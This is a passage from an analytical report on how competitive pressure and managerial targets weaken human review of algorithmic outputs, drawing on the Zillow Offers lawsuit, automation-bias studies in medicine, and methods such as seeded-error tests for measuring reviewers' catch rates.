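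Much of the testimony fits Vaughan's account. Lund did not notice that his standard of proof had changed. Even Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, told the Rogers Commission that he had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience. Ham's e-mail fits less well, because she thought the argument for flying was poor and had let it pass. The agreement at Boeing to keep quiet about MCAS looks more like calculation, if the committee's chairman described it correctly.

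The difference affects how to find an accepted fault. If staff are sincere, they will honestly say no when asked whether they tolerate one, and threatening to punish them for it will change little. An outsider will learn more from the problem log, where sincere staff will have recorded each waiver and their reasons for it. If managers know about the danger and have decided to accept it, it may not be in the log, and the outsider depends on an employee who is willing to disclose it.

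## Tracing how competition overrules the people who check

Boeing's rivalry with Airbus shaped its decisions over years, and it is hard to trace the effect of that pressure on any one engineer. Competitive pressure reached individual staff much more directly at Zillow, an American property website that bought and resold houses through a business called Zillow Offers. Former employees have described almost every step between a rival's lead in early 2021 and a number in a spreadsheet that pricing analysts could not change.

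Most of this detail comes from a lawsuit that shareholders filed in November 2021, accusing Zillow of misleading them about the business. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* from the lead plaintiff, Jaeger (2022), draws on press reports and the accounts of unnamed former employees. The plaintiffs have money at stake, their lawyers chose whom to quote, and no trial has tested the allegations.

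### From a rival's lead to a locked cell

Until 2018 Zillow made most of its money from advertising and referral fees. It then began competing with companies called iBuyers, which use pricing software to make quick cash offers for houses, then repair and resell them. Opendoor had been doing this since 2014. Zillow planned to roughly break even on each house, with a "guardrail" of 2 per cent either way, and to earn its money from fees. This could be profitable only if it bought a very large number of houses, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, set a goal of 5,000 a month. He told investors in 2019 that "we are in a race and we're racing to scale", and that the winner might take most of the market.

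In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 1,856 homes. One of the former employees was on a team that ran a dashboard, updated daily, showing progress against purchase goals. All the measures he listed were counts of offers and houses. Managers discussed the shortfall in purchases at monthly planning meetings of about fifty people. At a tense meeting that spring, a senior vice-president said, "This is code red," according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report that Jaeger quotes.

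Yet Zillow was making more on each house than it had planned. Its return before interest was 6.7 per cent in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.5 per cent in the next, well outside the guardrail. House prices were rising faster than the model predicted, so Zillow's offers were too low and many owners turned them down. This was an error under the company's rule, and raising the offers was a reasonable correction.

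Managers called the catch-up effort "Project Ketchup". Until then, offers had been based on the algorithm and on prices that analysts worked out in a spreadsheet. Former employees said that the system now added a sum to the analyst's price. One of these add-ons, the "gross pricing overlay", could be as much as 7 per cent. The employee from the dashboard team thought that the add-ons averaged about 4 per cent at the start of June and 7 to 8 per cent by July. An analyst remembered add-ons of around $10,000 at first, and later $75,000 on a house that he had priced at $800,000. He could change other figures in the spreadsheet, but not the add-on. In weekly e-mails, he was told not to be alarmed if his values changed.

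Zillow bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third.

### How managers answered the complaints

The analyst had a strong reason to object to the add-ons, because Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations and the add-ons were hurting his score. He also had evidence. When Zillow asked him to review houses that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, he concluded every time that the house would have sold at his price. But he could not override the add-ons, so he could only complain.

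He told his manager, who never followed up. He and his colleagues complained to the machine learning team on Slack, but the team insisted that the amounts were correct. The employee from the dashboard team asked his superior whether Zillow was worried about overpaying. His superior replied that he was not the one making the decisions, and that the company was now willing to take more risk. Another former employee said that local managers in the south-eastern United States stated openly at regional meetings that Zillow was deliberately overpaying on instructions from its leadership.

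Some staff therefore heard that the model was working as intended, and others that the company was overpaying deliberately. Both answers could be true. The analysts were checking whether an offer matched the value of the house, but if managers wanted the add-on to persuade more owners to sell, evidence that the offers were too high would not show that it was failing. The same could happen at the insurer. If managers have tuned the software to shorten rehabilitation stays, a reviewer's proof that stays have become shorter would only show them that the software works.

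In these accounts, staff complained freely, in writing and in front of managers, so Zillow might well have scored well on a survey of psychological safety. The analysts needed an answer from whoever was responsible for the purchase target, but their complaints went to people who either could not change the add-ons or were defending them.

To make its offers more attractive, Zillow had also reduced the amount it deducted for repairs, by doing less work on each house and paying contractors about a fifth less for that work. Many contractors objected by no longer taking jobs. They had to give a reason when they declined one, and at least one firm cited Zillow's low rates. In one south-eastern market, around 300 houses had previously been at some stage of renovation at any time. The number waiting for repairs alone reached about 700 by June and 1,000 by September.

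A former employee recalled that Barton mentioned slowing or stopping purchases when staff asked him about the backlog in July or August. Zillow stopped making new offers in October but still took ownership of 8,594 houses in the fourth quarter, because it had already signed the contracts. An objection would have had to succeed months earlier to prevent most of those purchases.

### The add-ons and the market

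Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it was closing its house-buying business and cutting a quarter of its staff. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company had sold only 3,032 houses in the third quarter. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter.

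Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes another reason, that a business large enough to be profitable would have needed too much capital. Fortune (2022) blamed the algorithm, which by spring 2021 was struggling to make accurate predictions in an overheated market. In a Business Insider article that Jaeger quotes, employees blamed managers more than software.

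Zillow Group (2026) has since given a fuller account in its petition to the US Supreme Court. It says it made manual adjustments to keep up with rising prices and avoid offering sellers too little. When price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, those adjustments "began to overshoot the mark".

A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. The write-down was about $31,000 for each house bought in the third quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the expected loss was nearly 8 per cent of the price. Houses sold in the second quarter had made 5.8 per cent, so the result had worsened by 13 or 14 percentage points. Add-ons averaging 7 or 8 per cent would account for a little over half of that, and slower price growth and the repair backlog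 could account for the rest. The estimate depends on one former employee's memory of the average add-on.

The two sides differ more on what happened once the market turned. The company says its old adjustments became wrong as conditions changed. The analyst recalled that Zillow was still extending them, with add-ons applied to about 10 per cent of offers at first, almost half by the summer and 90 per cent by September. The employee from the dashboard team thought that Project Ketchup in effect ended around August, when purchases were on course to meet the annual goal, but that the add-ons stayed in place. If they are right, Zillow kept raising its bids after the original reason for doing so had gone. Dated pricing records would show which account is correct.

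It is also unclear who set the amounts. The employee from the dashboard team said the pricing team did, and that nobody had altered the algorithm. The analyst believed the add-ons reflected the machine learning team's forecast of a house's value 60 to 90 days ahead, which would make them the output of a second model, but he could give no specific basis for this. On either account, someone decided that the people whose job was to check the price could not change the add-ons, and better software would not have prevented that decision.

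### Where the lawsuit stands

Judges have ruled only on whether the case could go ahead. The law firm Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* reports that in December 2022 the trial judge let most of the claims proceed, including the allegation that people inside the company widely knew of the add-ons. In its *Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed the shareholders to sue as a group. The order repeats the complaint's allegation that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7 per cent, but the judge did not decide whether it was true.

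An appeals court upheld the order in September 2025. According to its memorandum, included in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), Zillow argued that it had not revealed its use of manual overlays until later in November 2021, after the period covered by the suit. This argument presupposes that Zillow used them. The three judges thought the company's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired".

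The trial judge had set a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, Wolfe (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. About three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the case, without admitting wrongdoing. Stempel (2026) reports in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that insurance will cover about $48 million of it. The settlement still needs the judge's approval, according to the shareholders' lawyers, Hagens Berman (2026). If he approves it, there will be no trial, and probably no ruling on what managers told the analysts. The suit was in any case about what Zillow told investors. A company may ignore its pricing analysts without breaking securities law, provided it does not mislead shareholders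 about how it sets prices.

### Evidence from other industries

Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin competed with Zillow in the same housing market, and none of them closed its home-buying business that autumn, so competition alone cannot explain what happened at Zillow. A company with no rivals could have set the same purchase target and locked the same cell. Studies that compare many firms give a better idea of how much competition contributes.

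The most direct evidence comes from garages that test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of the vehicles they tested, and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. Drivers want their vehicles to pass and the pollution affects everyone else, so a garage can lose business when its mechanic tests honestly. These are correlations, but the loss of customers after a failed test shows how competition could put pressure on the person doing the test.

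Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied another business in which the customer pays for the check. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, and two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, had long dominated the market. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the older two gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. But Fitch did not gain share at random, and the industries where it grew may have differed in ways that also affected ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) accounted for such differences and found no evidence that competition had inflated the ratings.

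Companies can be short of money for reasons other than competition. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had higher accident rates, particularly among smaller airlines. But accident rates kept falling after the government opened the industry to much fiercer competition in 1978. If competition harms safety by reducing profits, other improvements more than made up for it.

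Pressure to meet profit targets may matter more to worker safety than a company's lack of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, compared injury records from American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. Where a company met its forecast or only just beat it, about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness that year. Where it missed the forecast or beat it comfortably, the figure was about one in 27. The companies that met or just beat their forecasts had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. This could be coincidence in any single company, but the pattern across thousands of workplaces suggests that managers close to a target make up the shortfall through changes investors do not examine. The difference in injury rates was larger where unions had less presence, as one would expect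 if it helps to have someone who can object on the workers' behalf.

In the spring of 2021, Zillow was in a similar position, behind its target but close enough to reach it. A firm with no hope of meeting its target has less reason to overrule its reviewers.

There is also good evidence that competition can improve management. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper, Seiler and colleagues, 2015) studied public hospitals in England. To separate the effect of competition from other differences between areas, the study used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a close election, which leaves some areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. One additional rival nearby raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and its heart attack survival rate by 9.7 per cent.

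English hospitals competed under fixed prices, and prices were also restricted in the market covered by the emissions study, so firms had to attract customers with something other than a discount. For patients that was a better chance of survival, and for drivers a better chance of passing the test. Competition seems to strengthen a check when the person choosing the firm benefits from it, and to weaken it when someone else does. It could have either effect on an insurer's reviewer. Patients want her to catch a stay that is too short, but an employer buying health cover for its staff may mostly compare premiums.

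Reputation and liability also discipline firms, and at Zillow they did so fairly fast. Zillow owned the overpriced houses, so the losses appeared in its own accounts within months, and its shares fell 32 per cent in two days. When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the loss falls on the patient, so the same market could leave the error uncorrected for years.

### Drift towards the boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation of how such pressures add up. He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third, the limit of safe operation, may cause an accident.

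Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by asking for more output at less cost, and staff move it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary. Each day people try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of particles in a fluid. The two pressures favour the variations that save money or effort, so the risk can grow without anyone deciding to increase it.

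People are slow to notice that they are nearing the safety boundary because it is often invisible until someone crosses it, whereas bankruptcy and exhaustion give plenty of warning. Backup protections make this worse. If a second reviewer catches what the first one misses, the first can read less carefully for a long time with no visible effect, and the second may be relying on the first in the same way. Rasmussen had little faith in campaigns urging staff to be careful, since the other pressures resume when the campaign ends. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

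Zillow had a visible boundary, the guardrail of 2 per cent, but applied it to the return on houses it had already sold, which it had bought weeks or months earlier. When it announced a second-quarter return of 5.8 per cent in August 2021, the add-ons were at or near their full size. Had the houses in that figure carried an add-on of 7 or 8 per cent, the return would have been roughly −1 to −2 per cent, at the edge of the guardrail. A manager who expected prices to keep rising could sincerely have thought the plan safe. The analysts were better placed to give a useful warning, because they could compare each offer with the house's value on the day of the offer.

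Rasmussen's model is qualitative, so nobody can use it to calculate how close a particular firm is to the boundary. It also fits Zillow imperfectly, because it describes gradual drift as staff adopt convenient shortcuts, whereas managers with the authority to introduce the add-ons did so deliberately. The model describes the reviewers better, since an analyst whose figure has been replaced for a few weeks has reason to spend less time working it out.

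The model doesn't require a competitor. Any fixed budget or deadline can supply the first pressure, as the space station's deadline did at NASA. Australia's government also had no rivals when it introduced the Robodebt scheme in 2015. Software spread a welfare recipient's annual income evenly across the year, compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight, and raised a debt if the figures disagreed, so anyone with irregular work could appear to owe money. The government had counted on saving more than a billion Australian dollars. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the law, but a royal commission found in 2023 that the proposal sent to ministers had left the warning out.

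### Pressure to use AI

Zillow's managers pressed staff to buy more houses, but checking can also weaken where nobody has raised an output target, because many employers now press staff to use AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Half of the employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Two-thirds of those who used it at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

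In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of how 319 office workers used generative AI tools. People who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. Some said they lacked the time to think critically, including a salesperson who said he had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job.

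His explanation has the same elements as the Zillow case, but within one person's day. As evidence, though, both surveys are weaker than the study of emissions tests, because they rely on what people say about themselves and don't compare firms that face more competition with firms that face less. To make that comparison, a researcher would need records from many firms of how often reviewers correct a system's errors, before and after a rival enters the market, but few firms keep such records and fewer would publish them.

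### Following a target down to the reviewer

Someone checking a firm can trace competitive pressure along the path it took at Zillow, from outside the company inwards. Suppose a rival of the insurer has promised employers a decision on every claim within two days.

1. **What has the firm promised in response, and to whom?** A sales team may have matched the two days in a contract. A promise to investors, like Barton's 5,000 houses a month, is harder to withdraw than an internal goal.
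2. **Which teams have a goal that depends on the promise?** The checker should look at the dashboard that managers see each morning. If it shows claims closed and days taken but nothing about wrong decisions, only a missed goal will get their attention.
3. **What did someone change in the system to meet the goal?** It might be a threshold, a default number of days, or a rule that approves the software's answer if nobody opens the file within an hour. The change should have a date, an owner and a written reason.
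4. **Can the reviewer see the change and depart from it?** Zillow's analyst could see the add-on but not alter it. A reviewer who sees only the final figure would not even know what to complain about.
5. **Does the change affect how the firm scores her?** If it makes her look slow or inaccurate, she will either object or give up, and her manager should know which.
6. **Who answered when she complained?** The developers can say whether the software does what it should. Only the person who owns the two-day promise can say whether the firm should keep it, and the checker should ask to see that person's reply.
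7. **How many more decisions will the firm make before it learns that the first ones were wrong?** If patients take ninety days to show the effects of a short stay and the insurer decides 300 such claims a week, it will have made nearly 4,000 by then.
8. **When does the change end?** Managers often introduce an exceptional setting to catch up and have no plan for removing it. If the insurer has been meeting the two-day promise since March and the setting is still there in September, someone should be able to explain what it is now for.

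## Testing whether staff still catch wrong outputs

Suppose the insurer has matched its rival's two-day promise, and someone wants to know whether its reviewers still notice the software's errors. Managers will probably offer the override rate, because the system already records it.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations in a month, 400 of them wrong, and reviewers override 200. That 2 per cent override rate doesn't show how many of the errors they caught. If 180 of the 200 overridden recommendations were wrong, the reviewers caught 45 per cent of the errors. If only 20 were wrong, they caught 5 per cent.

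| | 180 of the 200 overridden outputs were wrong | 20 of the 200 overridden outputs were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 45% | 5% |
| Right outputs changed needlessly | 20 | 180 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 240 | 560 |

The bottom row assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it and that overriding a correct one creates an error. In the right-hand column, the reviewers increase the number of wrong decisions, which would have been 400 with the software alone. They are barely better than chance at catching errors, since overriding 200 files at random would catch about 2 per cent of them.

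A fall in the override rate is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading the files. Setting a target for the rate would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing files at random.

The insurer needs to know what share of wrong outputs its reviewers catch and what share of correct ones they change needlessly. To calculate either share, it must know which outputs were wrong. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

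### Professionals given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

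That score averages all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen an error.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears more directly on production pressure. Twenty-eight pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7 per cent), a participant whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold followed wrong advice and moved to the wrong side. In another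 29, correct advice led a participant to fix a wrong estimate, and accuracy improved overall.

People abandoned a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But in those cases the average estimate was 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it. A firm that counted only the number of mistakes would have missed that they were larger under time pressure. The numbers are small, and nobody repeated the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the 38 cases. The 7 per cent is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the advice was right, so it does not mean that staff caught 93 per cent of the errors.

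Results look much worse when researchers count only the cases with wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

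In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with 70 per cent of the AI's false negatives. Yet using the AI raised their overall accuracy, on a standard measure, from 68.9 to 90.0 per cent. An employer can therefore gain a great deal from a system even when staff miss most of the errors it still makes.

Staff may also recognise that an output is wrong and still follow it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists categorised breast images and then chose how to manage each patient. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where they categorised the image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate.

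Some of this deference has little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried, according to a summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

People also reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public both did this more often than they followed wrong advice on an identification task. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion from an AI as after a wrong one from a colleague. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias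 seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions, so an insurer can't rely on medical studies to tell how often its own reviewers catch wrong outputs.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

Experiments with invented cases may exaggerate the problem, because a doctor in a trial knows that no patient will suffer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives the staff of its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call, and they decide whether to send someone to investigate. After the tool went live in August 2016, a technical fault fed it some wrong data, so the researchers could later compare the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have given.

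The county expected staff to investigate the highest-risk cases and required a supervisor's approval to skip one. Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled highest-risk, but 57 per cent of those that had the label because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who followed up these investigations offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low and to 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the hotline staff had chosen well.

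De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did so well, but they offer plausible reasons. The staff could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, so they often had the correct data when the tool did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff, or staff with no time to open the records, might do worse. The study counted a score as mistaken if it differed from the one the tool should have produced. Most of the differences were small, and even the score the tool should have produced could be a poor guide to a child's safety.

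Even these staff seem to have corrected individual cases without noticing the fault. The researchers think staff might have spotted it if the tool had shown the data behind each score.

### Running a seeded error test

The insurer can create similar conditions on purpose with a seeded error test, in which it places known wrong outputs among real ones and counts how many its reviewers catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 2,784 online workers, which is a good template for such a test. The workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers knew the right answers and had chosen errors resembling those language models had made on the same task. They scored each person on seven tables, four of them with a wrong figure.

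The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, in roughly the same proportions. Beck and colleagues found that workers caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. At those rates, workers would catch about 72 per cent of the errors in a test where four-fifths were spelling errors, but about 41 per cent where four-fifths were rule errors. The insurer can start with past errors that it has confirmed, including short stays for patients who live alone. Reviewers must be able to detect every planted error from the file. If the notes never mention the stairs, missing the error reveals a gap in the records.

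The test should also include outputs that the insurer has confirmed are correct. Beck and colleagues required some workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers made fewer corrections and missed more errors, as one would expect when disagreeing takes more effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. A manager who counted only missed errors would have concluded that the requirement did nothing but harm.

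Reviewers should know that the insurer runs such tests, but not when or on which files. Planted errors must also be rare. In the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a reviewer who met errors that often at work would soon start checking everything. If planted errors make up 1 per cent of her files, she has little reason to change how she reads. The test takes longer at that rate, since 200 planted errors require 20,000 claims, or two months' work at the insurer.

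No patient should go home early because of a test. The safest test files are closed claims with new names and dates, for which the insurer already knows how the patient recovered. If reviewers would recognise those, the insurer can use live claims that an experienced nurse has already decided, and send out the nurse's decision whatever the reviewer enters. Someone outside the claims department should keep the list of planted files, check each evening that none has reached a patient or a hospital, and keep them out of the data used to retrain the software.

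The insurer should score the final decision as well as any comment on the file, because the trainee radiologists often identified the right category and then followed the wrong advice. It should also record the size of each missed error in days of care, because the pathology experiment suggests that a higher workload might make each miss worse without changing the number of misses.

If reviewers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate *p* is 30 per cent. An approximate 95 per cent interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of planted errors, which gives about 24 to 36 per cent. For the 40 errors that involved patients who live alone, the same catch rate would have an interval of 16 to 44 per cent, which is too wide to be much use.

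The formula also treats the 200 results as independent. If five reviewers each handled 40 planted files and one of them was exhausted, her misses would all have the same cause. To allow for this, statisticians divide *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of planted files per reviewer and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. Even if *ρ* is only 0.05, the 200 files give about as much information as 68 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 19 to 41 per cent. Spreading the errors across more reviewers narrows the interval more than giving each reviewer more errors.

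After a first test to set a baseline, the insurer should test again whenever it raises a daily quota, changes a bonus or installs a new version of the software, using fresh files with the same mix of errors. If the catch rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent with 200 errors in each test, the fall is probably real, because the interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points. A fall from 30 to 25 per cent could easily be chance. Where possible, the insurer should raise the quota for a random half of its teams and test everyone in the same weeks. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of a flu outbreak or new trainees for an effect of the quota.

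Beck and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors, while a small bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. The link with scepticism was a correlation, and the participants were online workers. Still, an insurer that has been losing its sceptical staff has good reason to run the test again.

### Checking real decisions

Reviewers who catch planted errors may still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant. To find those, the insurer has to check some real decisions, starting with the overrides. In the example of 10,000 recommendations, an expert who examined 50 of the 200 overrides should agree with about 45 of them in the better case and about 5 in the worse one. This check would take a few days and settle which case applies.

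The insurer also needs to check a random sample of accepted outputs, because checking overrides cannot reveal errors that the reviewers let through. Suppose the expert agrees with 180 of the 200 overrides and finds 22 errors in a sample of 1,000 accepted outputs. Scaled up to all 9,800 accepted outputs, that is about 216 missed errors, so the reviewers caught 180 of about 396 errors, or 45 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 37 and 59 per cent. This method costs more than planting errors and is less precise, but it covers the errors the software actually makes.

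The expert should decide each case from the file before seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's. Otherwise the two reviewers may agree because they read the same recommendation. In the ultrasound study, agreement between readers rose from 26 to 72 per cent when they had AI assistance. Accuracy also rose, but agreement would have risen just as much if the readers had shared a mistake. Where the expert disagrees with the first reviewer, a third person should decide who was right, since the expert can also be wrong.

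The insurer should also count the complaints its staff make about the software. For each one, it should record the date, who answered, what changed and, if nothing changed, why. Marking a complaint "closed" is not enough, since Marshall's staff marked the O-ring problem closed five days before Challenger's last flight. The insurer should also track how many complaints lead to a change, because a count of complaints alone would have suggested healthy dissent at Zillow, where analysts complained often about the add-ons but almost none of their complaints changed anything.

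Few complaints may mean that the software works well, that reviewers no longer notice its errors, or that they notice but have stopped telling anyone. A seeded error test can help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers catch only 5 per cent of planted errors, their silence is no evidence that the software is sound. If the insurer plants the same fault in 50 files and reviewers correct it in 30, but nobody reports a pattern, they can see the fault and the insurer should ask why nobody mentioned it. Each reviewer may have seen too few cases to recognise a pattern, or they may have learned that reporting one is a waste of time.

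A rise in complaints can be a good sign, since teams that feel safe admitting mistakes tend to report more of them. Reversals on appeal are a poor substitute for any of these measures, because few patients appeal and those who do may not be typical.

### The case for limiting overrides

A manager could accept everything so far and still want fewer overrides, and good evidence from real businesses supports her.

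Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of those hired left within 99 days, so replacing staff was expensive. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Testing increased the time people stayed by about 26 per cent at locations where managers overruled the test at an average rate, but by only about 9 per cent where that rate was one standard deviation higher.

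Individual managers showed the same pattern. When the researchers compared managers at the same location and adjusted for differences between their applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7 per cent less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, their hires should have stayed longer.

The firms did not assign discretion at random, and the data did not include job offers. If all of a manager's green applicants had turned her down, she would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red ones hired ahead of them, but only 4 per cent longer than the yellow ones, a difference that could have been chance. Managers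 also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity. Where the researchers had data on output per hour, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants at a car parts seller reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent when they could override a data-driven tool. They raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars need it.

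Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) then tested a different kind of discretion in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. In an experiment covering 17,476 products, 24 merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecast that a stock-control algorithm used to make its decisions. This raised profitability by 4.92 per cent compared with using the software alone. The two results may differ for several reasons, but together they suggest that staff can know something valuable about demand without being good at turning it into a decision.

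The direction of an adjustment also matters. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. Optimism about sales may explain the difference.

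In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tried to separate good overrides from bad ones before they took effect. The online fashion retailer Zalando uses an algorithm to set discounts, which managers who specialise in categories such as men's outdoor clothing can increase. The managers know about trends that the algorithm has no data on, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it. The researchers used the company's own forecasts to rank proposed overrides by the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's.

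A first experiment, on about 33,000 products, blocked a random selection of the lower-ranked half of the overrides. This more than tripled profit on the affected products, though probably from a low base, since some had been making a loss. A second experiment, on about 650,000 products, blocked all overrides in the treatment group. On the products that managers had wanted to change, revenue fell by 38 per cent and profit did not change detectably. Blocking the higher-ranked overrides reduced profit. Zalando would therefore do best to allow those and block the rest.

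There are two reasons for caution about copying this. The experiments lasted 15 and 13 days, while managers often cut prices to clear stock that would otherwise sit unsold for longer. The ranking also depends on the company's forecasts. It worked on average, but if a forecast misses a new trend, the ranking may block the manager who has noticed the trend.

### Telling informed disagreement from noise

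Most of these studies judged overrides by what the employer wanted, such as longer service or higher profit. That standard is reasonable for pricing a coat, but at the insurer, a reviewer who approves thirty days instead of fourteen always costs the company money. A filter like Zalando's, applied to profit, would therefore block the overrides that patients most need. Before judging its reviewers, the insurer has to define an error in terms of the care the patient needed.

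Once it has done so, it can compare reviewers with the software on the cases where they disagree. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that when at least five of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances, or 88 per cent. Several people who reach the same conclusion separately are more likely to be right than one person alone. If the insurer gives a disputed claim to three more reviewers without showing them the software's answer, and they choose 12, 20 and 35 days, the original override may have been little more than a guess.

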